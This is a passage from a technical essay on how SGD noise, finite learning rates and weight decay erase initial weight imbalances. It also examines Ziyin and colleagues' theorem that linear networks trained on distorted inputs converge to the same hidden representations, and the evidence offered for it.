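Noise matters because it keeps $g$ from vanishing, and the finite step turns each non-zero $g$ into a small loss of imbalance. Noise does not push the weights along the valley directly. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Mechanics* that the symmetry holds for every batch, so the random part of the gradient has no component along the valley either. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, also regard the finite step as arguably the essential cause, but report that in practice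 models reach balance much more easily with SGD than with full batches.

### Large steps without noise

Full-batch training can also keep $g$ from vanishing if the steps are too long for the solution to be stable. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature $s$, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta s$, so the weights overshoot by more each step once $s$ exceeds $2/\eta$. The sharpness at a point is the largest curvature there. At A's solution the sharpness is $u^2 + v^2 = 4.46$, so that solution is unstable for any learning rate above about 0.45.

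Suppose A's first channel starts at (2, 0.1) as before, but trains on full batches with $\eta = 0.5$. Its product $uv$ jumps from 0.2 to 1.84, then to 0.08, 1.37, 0.77 and 1.08, before it settles at 1. The imbalance falls from 3.99 to 2.07 and stays there, since the sharpness is now only 2.88. The CKA with B ends at 0.92 instead of 0.85, and fewer than ten steps had an appreciable effect.

Larger networks trained on full batches often sharpen until they reach the threshold $2/\eta$ and then hover there, oscillating, a regime that researchers call the edge of stability. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study the two-weight network in this regime by following the smooth path around which the weights oscillate. They prove that the imbalance shrinks for as long as the oscillation lasts, and that it generally freezes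 at a value other than zero. For the task $uv = 1$, a stable end point must satisfy

$$|u^2 - v^2| \le 2\sqrt{1/\eta^2 - 1}$$

which is 3.46 at $\eta = 0.5$ and about 200 at $\eta = 0.01$. At ordinary learning rates, then, stability alone would force very little erasure in a network this small. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) has a matching result for deep linear networks. To leading order, the drift towards balance is zero below the threshold, and at intermediate learning rates it stops at partial balance.

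Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, analyses a two-factor model exactly and finds that persistent label noise keeps drawing the weights towards balance below the edge of stability, where their imbalance would otherwise stop changing.

### The penalty on squared gradients

The exact identity holds for a two-weight network. For other networks, researchers use backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics. They look for a continuous path through the points where the finite steps land, and for the loss that this path descends. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied the method to gradient descent.

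Suppose the path follows $\dot\theta = -\nabla L - \eta F$ for some unknown correction $F$. After a time $\eta$, a Taylor expansion puts it at

$$\theta_0 - \eta\nabla L - \eta^2 F + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H\nabla L$$

up to terms of order $\eta^3$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The last term appears because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent uses the gradient at the start for the whole step and lands at $\theta_0 - \eta\nabla L$. The two agree if $F = \frac12 H\nabla L$, and this is the gradient of $\frac14\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. Gradient descent therefore follows, to this order, gradient flow on

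$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$$

We can check the correction on the loss $\theta^2/2$. Starting from $\theta = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$, one step of gradient descent moves to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the corrected loss.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the result to random batches. Averaged over all the orders in which an epoch's batches could arrive, SGD stays close to gradient flow on

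$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L_B\rVert^2 = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L_B - \nabla L\rVert^2$$

The added penalty is the entropic term. It has two parts, which Ziyin's slides attribute to discretisation and stochastic sampling. The discretisation part depends on the full gradient. It comes from the step size alone and is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, including everywhere along a valley of solutions. The sampling part measures how much batch gradients vary around their average, and it remains nonzero at a solution as long as the examples' gradients differ there. For small batches, it is proportional to $\eta$ divided by the batch size.

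Smith and colleagues conclude that a network at a lowest point of the full loss is also at a lowest point of the corrected loss for full-batch training. They add that with random batches this may not be true unless the network can fit every training example exactly.

In the two-weight network, the squared gradient is $g^2(u^2 + v^2)$. The average of $g^2$ is fixed along the valley $uv = 1$, so the penalty is lowest where $u^2 + v^2$ is lowest, at $u = v$. Gradient flow on the corrected loss shrinks the imbalance at the rate $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ per unit of time. This is a fraction $\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$ per step, which agrees with the exact identity.

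The penalty also affects representations. For a layer that multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix, Ziyin's slides give one example's contribution to the penalty as the squared gradient at the layer's output times $\lVert h\rVert^2$. Large activations therefore increase the penalty more when that gradient is large.

The derivation is valid only when the learning rate times the number of batches in an epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. At $\eta = 0.1$ with 391 batches in an epoch, the product is about 39. But they also found that explicitly adding the penalty to the loss at small learning rates raised test accuracy towards the level reached at large ones. This suggests that the term describes a real effect even where the derivation doesn't hold.

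### Balanced gradients

For a neuron with many weights, the exact one-step calculation still works, but its result is less tidy. With $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ for the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron and $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ for their batch gradients, one step of SGD changes

$$\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{by}\quad \eta^2\left(\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right)$$

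The drift ends when the squared gradients on the two sides are equal on average, even if the weights are far from equal. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) gives the corresponding result for whole layers of a ReLU network, where the drift is exactly $\eta^2$ times a sum of gradient differences.

If the hidden neurons in the previous section's network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs are linear, and both the inputs and the remaining errors are random, independent and equally large in every direction, then the average of $\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$ is proportional to $784\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$, and that of $\lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ to $10\,\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$. The gradients balance when the sum of the squared incoming weights is 78.4 times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. SGD would therefore drive a neuron that starts with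 equal sums away from equality. It would still erase the starting weights, because the end point depends on the data and the shape of the network, not on the initial weights.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proved such a law of balance for rescaling. Ziyin, Li and colleagues extended it to a wider class of symmetries. They proved that each valley has exactly one balance point, sometimes infinitely far away, and that SGD drifts towards it from either side. The main exception is again a network that fits every training example exactly. They dismiss this case for large language models, which have far more training text than they could fit. A small image classifier trained repeatedly on the same photographs can come close to fitting them all exactly.

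The paper describes the balance point as independent of the initialisation, which is true only within one valley. Two runs that end in different valleys have different balance points, and the theorem gives no reason to expect both runs to end in the same valley.

The experiments agree with the theory where it applies. In a deep linear network trained without weight decay on handwritten digits, the middle layers converged to the same norm whether their starting norms were equal or randomly different. Ziyin and colleagues also ran SGD and full-batch training from the same starting weights on a matrix factorisation task. SGD reached the predicted balance, but full-batch training ended more than an order of magnitude away.

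They also trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce 40 random inputs, adding noise to the targets. The noise had five times as much variance in one coordinate as in each of the others. After 10,000 iterations of SGD, the covariance of the hidden layer matched the linear theory's prediction, while full-batch training produced a completely different covariance. A tanh neuron has no exact rescaling symmetry, so the effect seems to extend somewhat beyond the networks the theorem covers.

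### Weight decay as an eraser

Weight decay erases the imbalance without any help from gradients. Let $\lambda = 2\gamma$, so that each step multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before subtracting the gradient. In the two-weight network, the exact identity becomes

$$u'^2 - v'^2 = \left[(1 - \eta\lambda)^2 - \eta^2 g^2\right](u^2 - v^2)$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, weight decay alone halves the imbalance in about 6,900 steps. It continues to shrink the imbalance after the network has fitted every example.

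Weight decay also shrinks the imbalance in continuous time. Under gradient flow, the imbalance decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Like any smooth gradient flow, this process is reversible in principle over any finite time. A network can therefore lose the practical trace of its starting balance without noise or finite steps, which qualifies the claim that irreversibility causes the erasure.

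Kunin and colleagues put both effects into one formula. If $\Delta(t)$ is the difference between the squared norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, then

$$\Delta(t) = e^{-2\lambda t}\,\Delta(0) + \eta\int_0^t e^{-2\lambda(t-\tau)}\left(\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right)d\tau$$

The starting imbalance fades exponentially, while the gradients keep adding new imbalance during training. The formula's predictions nearly matched the measured curves for VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights, trained on the Tiny ImageNet photographs for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256. The predictions use gradients recorded during the run, so they explain the drift afterwards rather than forecast it.

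Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a run of this length takes about 39,000 steps. According to the formula, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves about 46 per cent of the starting imbalance after those steps, and a weight decay of 0.005 leaves almost none. How much of the imbalance remains after an ordinary training run therefore depends heavily on weight decay, which practitioners usually choose for other reasons.

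Weight decay and gradient noise lead to different places. Marcotte and colleagues observe that the quantities conserved by plain gradient flow are all zero at an optimum of the loss with weight decay, which for a neuron means equal sums of squares on its two sides. With both forces present, *Neural Thermodynamics* gives the compromise for each neuron:

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert g_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right] = 4\gamma\left(\lVert w_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\right)$$

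In the example with 784 inputs, the ratio of the two sums of squares would settle between 1 and 78.4. Two training runs of the same network with different weight decay should therefore end with different hidden scales, even if neither result depends on its seed.

### What happens when the learning rate drops

If large steps penalise large gradients, gradients should grow when the steps become smaller. Ziyin and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18, an image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The gradient norm rose at the first cut. The second cut had little effect, which they attributed to the learning rate already being very small.

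Their claim that only the entropic loss can explain the rise is too strong if it means that the network moved to different features. ResNet-18 normalises the activations after its convolutions, so the length of the weights before each normalisation doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to those weights, and by Pythagoras each step adds exactly $\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to their squared length. Weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Kunin and colleagues derive the resulting equilibrium, $\eta\lVert g\rVert^2 = 2\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$.

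Gradients in such layers are inversely proportional to the length of the weights, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate eventually shortens the weights by a factor of about 1.8 and enlarges the gradients by the same factor. If the ResNet-18 run used weight decay, as most such runs do, some of the rise may have come from the shorter weights. The finite-step effect would still be the cause, but the features could have stayed the same.

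In a newer experiment, Ziyin and colleagues trained a small transformer to reverse sequences of 16 symbols. They replaced 5 per cent of the target symbols at random, which kept the gradients from vanishing on every example. They used Adam for up to 1,000 iterations, then raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates. A linear model showed the opposite, as classical theory predicts for a loss with a single minimum, where the weights cannot move to a solution with smaller fluctuations.

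### Measuring irreversibility

*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (May 2026) considers any update of the form $\theta \to \theta - \eta U(\theta)$ in which $U$ is the gradient of some function. To leading order, its four measures of irreversibility all give the potential

$$\phi = \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert U\rVert^2$$

which for gradient descent is the penalty of Barrett and Dherin.

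One measure is the discretisation error, the correction a continuous path needs to match the finite steps. The calculation is the same as above, with $U$ in place of the gradient.

Another method, which the paper calls time renormalisation, replaces each step with two half-steps and adjusts the update rule so that together they reach the same point as the original step. This adjustment adds $\frac{\eta}{8}\lVert U\rVert^2$ to the potential. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total added is $\frac{\eta}{8}(1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \dots)\lVert U\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert U\rVert^2$.

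Time-reversal asymmetry is the round-trip miss from Ziyin's slides. To leading order, the miss is $\eta^2 JU$, which equals $2\eta\nabla\phi$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $U$. For the loss $\theta^2/2$, the miss is $\eta^2\theta$, or 0.01 for a weight that starts at 1 with $\eta = 0.1$.

These three agree because each depends on how much $U$ changes during a step. Entropy production in physics is instead the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a path and the probability of the same path in reverse. This ratio has no sensible value for a training step. The rule that moves a weight from 1 to 0.9 never moves it from 0.9 to 1, so the reverse probability is zero and the ratio is infinite.

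Ziyin and colleagues avoid this by adding hypothetical Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every step. From 0.9 the rule gives 0.81, so the noise must add 0.19 to return the weight to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then $0.19^2/2\sigma^2$, or about $0.018/\sigma^2$. Their leading-order formula, $2\eta^2\lVert U\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, gives $0.02/\sigma^2$. They multiply by $\sigma^2$ before taking the noise to zero, which leaves the finite number $8\eta\phi$.

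The entropy in this result thus measures squared step length, not heat from the computer or bits of information lost in training. On a constant slope, $\lVert U\rVert^2$ and the entropy production are both positive, yet a step forward followed by a step back returns the weights exactly to the start. Erasure depends on how $\phi$ varies from place to place. If $\phi$ is large but equal everywhere along a valley, the weights don't drift along it, and their position there still depends on where they started.

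In numerical tests with SGD, the four measures coincided at small learning rates and differed at larger ones, though all four kept rising. Their agreement therefore holds only for small steps, and networks are often trained with large ones.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (Okanohara, 2026) uses "irreversibility" in a different sense. It treats training as the movement of a population of possible networks and defines entropy production as the average squared speed of that movement, added up over the run. By that definition even gradient flow produces entropy, so results about one kind of irreversibility don't apply to the other.

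### What survives

*Neural Thermodynamics* proves that a continuous symmetry of the loss must leave the norm of the weights unchanged if it is also a symmetry of the corrected loss, including weight decay, for every learning rate and weight decay close to the ones in use. Rescaling a neuron changes the norm, so training breaks that symmetry and selects one point in the valley.

This theorem relies partly on weight decay. Adding the same number to all of a softmax layer's weights for one input changes their norm but not the gradients, so the penalty on squared gradients stays the same. SGD without weight decay conserves the sum of those weights exactly, at any step size and with any batches, so the sum still depends on the seed after training. This is harmless because the sum doesn't affect the outputs or the gradients that reach earlier layers. Kunin and colleagues found that with weight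 decay, the sum decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, at a rate that depends only on the weight decay.

In general, the penalty breaks a continuous symmetry only where the transformation changes the gradient's length. Rotations never change it, so SGD does not systematically drift towards one rotated solution over another in a linear layer, or between the queries and keys of a basic attention head. The final orientation can therefore still depend on the starting weights. The orientation doesn't affect CKA, but it can determine which mix of features each neuron represents.

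Swapping neurons also leaves the norm unchanged, and it remains a symmetry of training under Adam as well as SGD because Adam applies the same rule to every weight. Rotation is not a symmetry under Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's own gradient size. In the simplest version, the update keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) then produces an update of length 1. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which produces an update of (1, 1), with length 1.41. Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinates in which the network stores its weights, and it could in principle favour one division of features among neurons where SGD favours none.

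*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends backward error analysis to Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp. A conservation law can break, however, without erasing the starting weights. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that the balance between two layers generally drifts even in continuous time if one layer's updates are twice as large as the other's. In the two-weight network, with $v$ moving at double speed, $u^2 - v^2$ changes but $2u^2 - v^2$ stays constant for the whole run, so it preserves as much information about the starting weights as $u^2 - v^2$ does when both weights move at the same speed.

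## The proof that linear networks can reach the same representation

SGD drifts along a valley of equally good solutions towards a point that does not depend on the starting weights, so two networks that differ only in their seeds could converge. But universality usually also covers models trained on different forms of data describing the same things, such as photographs and captions. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two linear networks end with the same representation even when one receives a distorted version of the other's inputs.

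### What the theorem states

The model is a stack of $D$ trainable matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Fixed invertible matrices stand before and after the stack, as a crude model of the rest of a larger network. Each network also sees the data through its own fixed invertible matrix $Z$, which represents one way of presenting the same information. The output is

$$f(x) = M_{\text{out}}\,W_D\cdots W_1\,M_{\text{in}}\,Z\,x$$

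The labels are $y = Vx + \varepsilon$, where $V$ is the mapping that both networks must learn and $\varepsilon$ is zero-mean noise independent of $x$.

Suppose that networks A and B are both wide enough to represent $V$, train without weight decay, and reach a global minimum of the loss with the entropic term added, in the limit of a vanishing learning rate. Then, for any hidden layer $i$ of A and any hidden layer $j$ of B,

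$$h_A^{\,i}(x) = c\,R\,h_B^{\,j}(x) \quad\text{for every } x$$

where $c$ is a number and $R$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection (and padded with zeros if the layers differ in width). A and B may differ in depth, width, fixed matrices and $Z$. The layers within a single network match one another too.

In this limit, the entropic term is too weak to change the function the network learns, but it still selects among the weights that minimise the ordinary loss. The theorem therefore describes the minimisers with the smallest average squared gradient, and almost all other minimisers are misaligned.

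### Why the distortion drops out

The core of the proof by Ziyin and Chuang fits in a few lines for two layers without the outer matrices. The network has to satisfy $W_2W_1Z = V$. Once it does, its error on each example is just the noise $\varepsilon$. Take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for $W_2$ is then the error times the hidden activations $h = W_1Zx$, and the gradient for $W_1$ is the error passed back through $W_2$ times the input $Zx$. The average squared gradient is

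$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\lVert h\rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W_2^\top\varepsilon\rVert^2\lVert Zx\rVert^2\right]$$

Because the noise is independent of the inputs, each average of a product is a product of averages:

$$S = a\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 + b\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_2^\top\varepsilon\rVert^2, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2,\quad b = \mathbb{E}\lVert Zx\rVert^2$$

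Now write $A = W_1Z$ for the map from the original input to the hidden layer, so that $h = Ax$ and the constraint becomes $W_2A = V$. Since $Z$ is invertible, some choice of $W_1$ gives any $A$ we like. The distortion now appears only in the number $b$, which affects nothing but the overall scale. If we write $A = (b/a)^{1/4}A'$ and $W_2 = (b/a)^{-1/4}W_2'$, the penalty becomes

$$S = \sqrt{ab}\,\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert A'x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert W_2'^\top\varepsilon\rVert^2\right)$$

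and the constraint is $W_2'A' = V$. Every network faces this same problem, whatever its $Z$.

The problem also has only one solution up to rotation. Ziyin and Chuang multiply $W_1$ by $e^{\lambda T}$ and $W_2$ by $e^{-\lambda T}$, which leaves the function unchanged. For a symmetric matrix $T$, the penalty along this path is a sum of growing and shrinking exponentials in $\lambda$, so it has at most one lowest point. Setting its slope to zero for every $T$ gives

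$$A'\,\Sigma_x A'^\top = W_2'^\top\,\Sigma_\varepsilon W_2'$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the noise. If both are identity matrices, this is the same kind of balance that gradient flow preserves between layers, and it again fixes the similarity of any two inputs. In general, the hidden layer is

$$h(x) \propto R\,\sqrt{\Lambda}\;Q^\top\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,x$$

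where $P\Lambda Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}V\Sigma_x^{1/2}$, a standard way of writing a matrix as a rotation, a stretch $\Lambda$ and another rotation. Only the rotation $R$ remains free. Single neurons in the two networks therefore need not match, although directions in activation space do.

In deeper networks, the same conditions force every middle matrix to be a rotation times a constant, so only the first and last matrices can stretch some directions more than others. This makes the match between every pair of layers less surprising than it sounds. Ziyin and Chuang write that "the intermediate layers do not do much meaningful computation." In a practical network, however, successive layers are supposed to represent different things.

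### An example with stretched inputs

Suppose the task is to reproduce two independent inputs, each with mean zero and variance 1, so $V$ is the identity. The label noise has variance 1 in each output. Network B receives $x$, while network A receives $Zx$ with $Z = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, so its first input is ten times larger. To give the same outputs as B, A must satisfy $W_2W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$.

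We can give each input its own channel and still reach the minimum. If a hidden activation is $k$ times the original input, the outgoing weight must be $1/k$. The noise has a total variance of 2 and A's inputs have a total variance of 101, so each channel adds $2k^2 + 101/k^2$ to the penalty. This is smallest at $k = (101/2)^{1/4} \approx 2.67$ for both channels, so A's hidden layer is $2.67x$. The same calculation for B, with 2 in place of 101, gives a hidden layer of $x$. The CKA between the two hidden layers is 1.

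A's first-layer weights are 0.267 and 2.67, which exactly undo the tenfold stretch. In the talk at the Bau Lab, Ziyin said that the first layer generally cancels $Z$. It can do so because the penalty depends on the size of the hidden activations and later weights, but not on the size of $W_1$.

Weight decay does penalise $W_1$ directly. Suppose it is the only force that moves the weights along the valley. The sum of squares is smallest when the two weights in each channel are equal, so they are both 0.316 in the first channel and both 1 in the second. The hidden activations are $3.16x_1$ and $x_2$, which is $Z^{1/2}x$. Their variances are 10 and 1, and the CKA with B is

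$$\frac{10 + 1}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}\times\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.77$$

Ziyin and colleagues prove the general version of this result, in which weight decay makes each layer undo an equal share of $Z$. With six layers and this $Z$, the CKA with B rises from 0.72 at the first hidden layer to 0.94 at the fifth.

When both forces act, the network ends up in between. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, adding the two penalties in this example gives a CKA of about 0.93 for a weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0005$ and 0.82 for $\lambda = 0.005$. So ordinary weight decay can noticeably reduce the alignment even when the theorem's other assumptions hold.

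### Same function, several representations

Braun and colleagues reached similar solutions by mapping out all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can solve a task, rather than asking which weights training would find. Most solutions to the task put almost no constraint on the hidden layer. In one example, the hidden activations for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, and the outputs are still correct.

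The table of similarities between inputs is unique within each of two special groups of solutions. The first group minimises the total size of the hidden activations plus the squared output weights, and the second minimises the squared weights of both layers. The entropic penalty selects the first group when every output has equal noise, and weak weight decay always selects the second. The two groups coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, so a difference appears in the example above only if $Z$ distorts the inputs.

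Networks from different groups have imperfectly similar representations even when they compute the same function. If one laboratory trains with strong weight decay and another with noisy gradients, both sets of networks could retain no information about their starting weights and still have different representations.

Braun and colleagues found that low error on new data and robustness to noisy inputs depend only on the overall function, so neither requires a constrained representation. Robustness to noise in the weights does require one, and it picks out the group with small hidden activations. Robustness to weight noise is linked to the entropic term because random errors in the weights and large gradients are both penalized more where the loss curves steeply. With equal label noise, the solution with the smallest gradients also has the lowest total curvature.

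A hidden layer can also be rearranged in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every image in the training set.

### What breaks the alignment

Ziyin and colleagues suggest treating perfect alignment as the default and looking for what disturbs it. Ziyin and Chuang list six causes of misalignment, including weight decay.

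Gradient flow is another, because it conserves the imbalance between layers. Small initial weights can still make different seeds agree, but they do not cancel a distortion of the inputs. In the example above, a network that starts balanced ends at $Z^{1/2}x$, just as it would with weight decay, and its CKA with B is again about 0.77.

Transforming the labels also breaks alignment. If network A must output $10x_1$ and $x_2$, and its noise grows in the same proportion, its hidden layer becomes proportional to $(10x_1, x_2)$ and its CKA with B falls to 0.71. Changing the noise alone has a similar effect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the first output and 1 in the second, the hidden layer is proportional to $(3.16x_1, x_2)$, and its CKA with a network trained on equal noise is 0.77. Ziyin and Chuang wrote in 2025 that no experiment had yet confirmed their prediction about transformed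 labels.

The theorem allows the networks' inputs to differ but requires the same labels. This seriously limits it as an explanation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which also covers models with different tasks. For example, a language model predicts the next word and an image classifier predicts a category, so their targets differ as well as their inputs.

Differences in the data also matter. If each network's inputs contain information that the other's lack, and the labels depend on it, the representations cannot match. Even samples from the same source can differ by chance. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the alignment of two deep linear networks that start from small weights and learn from independent noisy datasets.

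A network may also fail to reach a global minimum. In linear networks, training can stall at saddle points, where the network has learned only part of the task. If A has learned one of the two channels in the example and B has learned both, their CKA is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. The entropic term can also cause a network to stall. In the Bau Lab talk, Ziyin showed a two-weight model whose loss falls without limit as the weights grow. Above a critical learning rate, SGD drove both weights to zero, because the gradients are smallest there.

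The remaining cause is the edge of stability. The aligned solution may be too sharp for SGD to stay there at the learning rate in use. With $Z$ equal to the identity and noise of standard deviation 10 and 1, the aligned solution has a sharpness of about 8.5, but the valley also contains a solution with a sharpness of 2. At a learning rate of 0.5, any solution sharper than 4 is unstable, so SGD cannot settle at the aligned solution but can settle elsewhere in the valley. Ziyin and colleagues also found, in small linear networks with two outputs, that more unequal noise in the labels led to a sharper final solution.

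In a footnote, Ziyin and Chuang also require the errors that remain after training to be independent of the inputs. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because errors in real tasks are rarely independent of the inputs. A classifier, for example, makes larger errors on a blurred photograph than on a clear one. Without independence, the proof fails at the step that separates the averages. The second term of $S$ multiplies each squared error by $\lVert Zx\rVert^2$, so errors on inputs that $Z$ enlarges count for more. $Z$ can then change the shape of the hidden layer as well as its scale.

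As with erasure in general, the entropic term has no effect along the valley if the network fits every label exactly.

### A minimum is not a training run

The theorem compares networks that have already reached the minimum of an approximate loss, but it does not prove that SGD reaches that minimum. Ziyin and Chuang acknowledge that their proof does not use the learning dynamics and suggest that a separate proof of convergence may be possible. Elsewhere, Ziyin and colleagues write that SGD "converges" to the aligned state, which is more than the theorem establishes.

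The approximation also makes the order of two limits important. In the two-weight network, the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ after training for a time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) is roughly

$$c\,e^{-\eta\,t\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$$

where $c$ is its starting value and $g$ is the derivative of the batch loss. If $\eta$ goes to zero first, the exponential becomes 1 and the imbalance remains at $c$, however long training then lasts. If $t$ goes to infinity first, the imbalance vanishes, and it remains zero as $\eta$ shrinks. For the network in the previous sections that started with an imbalance of 3.99, one order gives a CKA of 0.85 with its balanced partner and the other gives 1.

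The theorem takes the limits in the second order, with unlimited training first and then a vanishing learning rate. Ziyin and Chuang argue that this is closer to practice than gradient flow, since real networks often train at the edge of stability. But a real run has a limited number of steps, and with a small learning rate it may end long before the imbalance disappears.

### Tests on trained networks

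Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 128 neurons in each hidden layer. For one network in each pair, they scrambled the images with a random matrix. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. In linear networks, every pair of layers became almost perfectly aligned, and networks with a smooth tanh nonlinearity gave a similar result. The layers aligned much less with the raw images, so the score was not high for every comparison.

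These results agree with the theorem's conclusion but only loosely test its explanation. The networks were trained for five epochs with Adam, whereas the theorem concerns global minima under SGD's penalty. Learning to sort digits also pushes images of the same digit together in any network, which by itself makes the similarity tables more alike. Separating the two explanations would require training the same networks with almost no entropic term.

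A second set of experiments varied batch size and weight decay. Pairs of two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons learned to imitate a fixed ReLU network, and one network in each pair again received transformed inputs. Alignment disappeared at large weight decay, as the theory broadly predicts, though strong weight decay can also interfere with learning. During training, alignment rose as the average squared gradient fell, and it tracked the gradient more closely than the loss.

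Batch size made little difference to alignment. Ziyin and colleagues count this as a success, because the minimum in the theorem does not depend on batch size. But larger batches slow the drift towards that minimum, so if noise causes the alignment, runs of equal length should show less of it when batches are larger. The result is easier to explain if the networks aligned for some other reason, or if all the runs were long enough for even the slowest drift to finish.

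They also compared vision transformers that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One pair had 86 million and about 300 million parameters, and another had 304 million and 633 million. On 300 images, the CKA scores between the models were clearly positive and generally higher in later layers than in the first ones. The scores were below perfect alignment, and without scores for untrained transformers, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity came from training.

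Ziyin and colleagues offer one theoretical reason to expect the result to extend to nonlinear networks, which is that a linear network approximates a nonlinear one well when the weights are small enough. But trained networks generally need larger weights to compute anything a linear network cannot. In the Bau Lab talk, Ziyin called the nonlinear case a huge open problem and was unsure whether even linear networks would align perfectly if they had skip connections.

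### Forgetting the start and being universal

The linear example qualifies the slogan "Irreversibility enables universal representation learning" by showing that erasing the starting point is not enough. Weight decay completely erases the starting imbalance, but the hidden layer $Z^{1/2}x$ still depends on how the data were presented. The entropic term succeeds because its lowest point in the valley happens to be where $Z$ cancels out.

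A network can also retain information about its initialization and still have the same representation as other networks. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer ReLU networks that learn a linear function from noiseless examples. With four or more hidden neurons, infinitely many hidden layers fit the function exactly. SGD would never leave any of them, because every gradient there is zero.

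Tsikouras and colleagues prove that if the starting weights are small enough, SGD nevertheless turns every neuron towards one of two opposite directions, those in which the target function rises or falls fastest. This happens early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero and the target alone determines how the neurons move. Neurons that start larger, or that already point the right way, end up contributing more to the final function. Their relative contributions then stay almost fixed, so the trained network retains information about its initialisation.

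That record does not affect the similarity between inputs. In the final network, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are nearly balanced, so its contribution to the similarity table is proportional to its share of the function. The target determines the total share of all neurons pointing in one direction. Two networks with different seeds may divide this total differently among their neurons, but they have nearly the same similarity table, and their CKA approaches 1 as the starting weights shrink. Small starting weights make the representations similar here, even though SGD never erases the differences between the neurons' shares.

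## Irreversible changes that lock in early accidents

The networks that Tsikouras and colleagues studied retain information about their starting weights and still end with matching representations. Conversely, training can leave two networks less alike by erasing an initial difference between neurons, if that difference would have been useful later.

### Why identical neurons cannot separate

A hidden layer with a single output computes $\sum_i u_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$. Let $\delta$ be the derivative of one example's loss $\ell$ with respect to this output. By the chain rule, the gradients for neuron $i$ are

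$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = \delta\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \delta\,u_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,x$$

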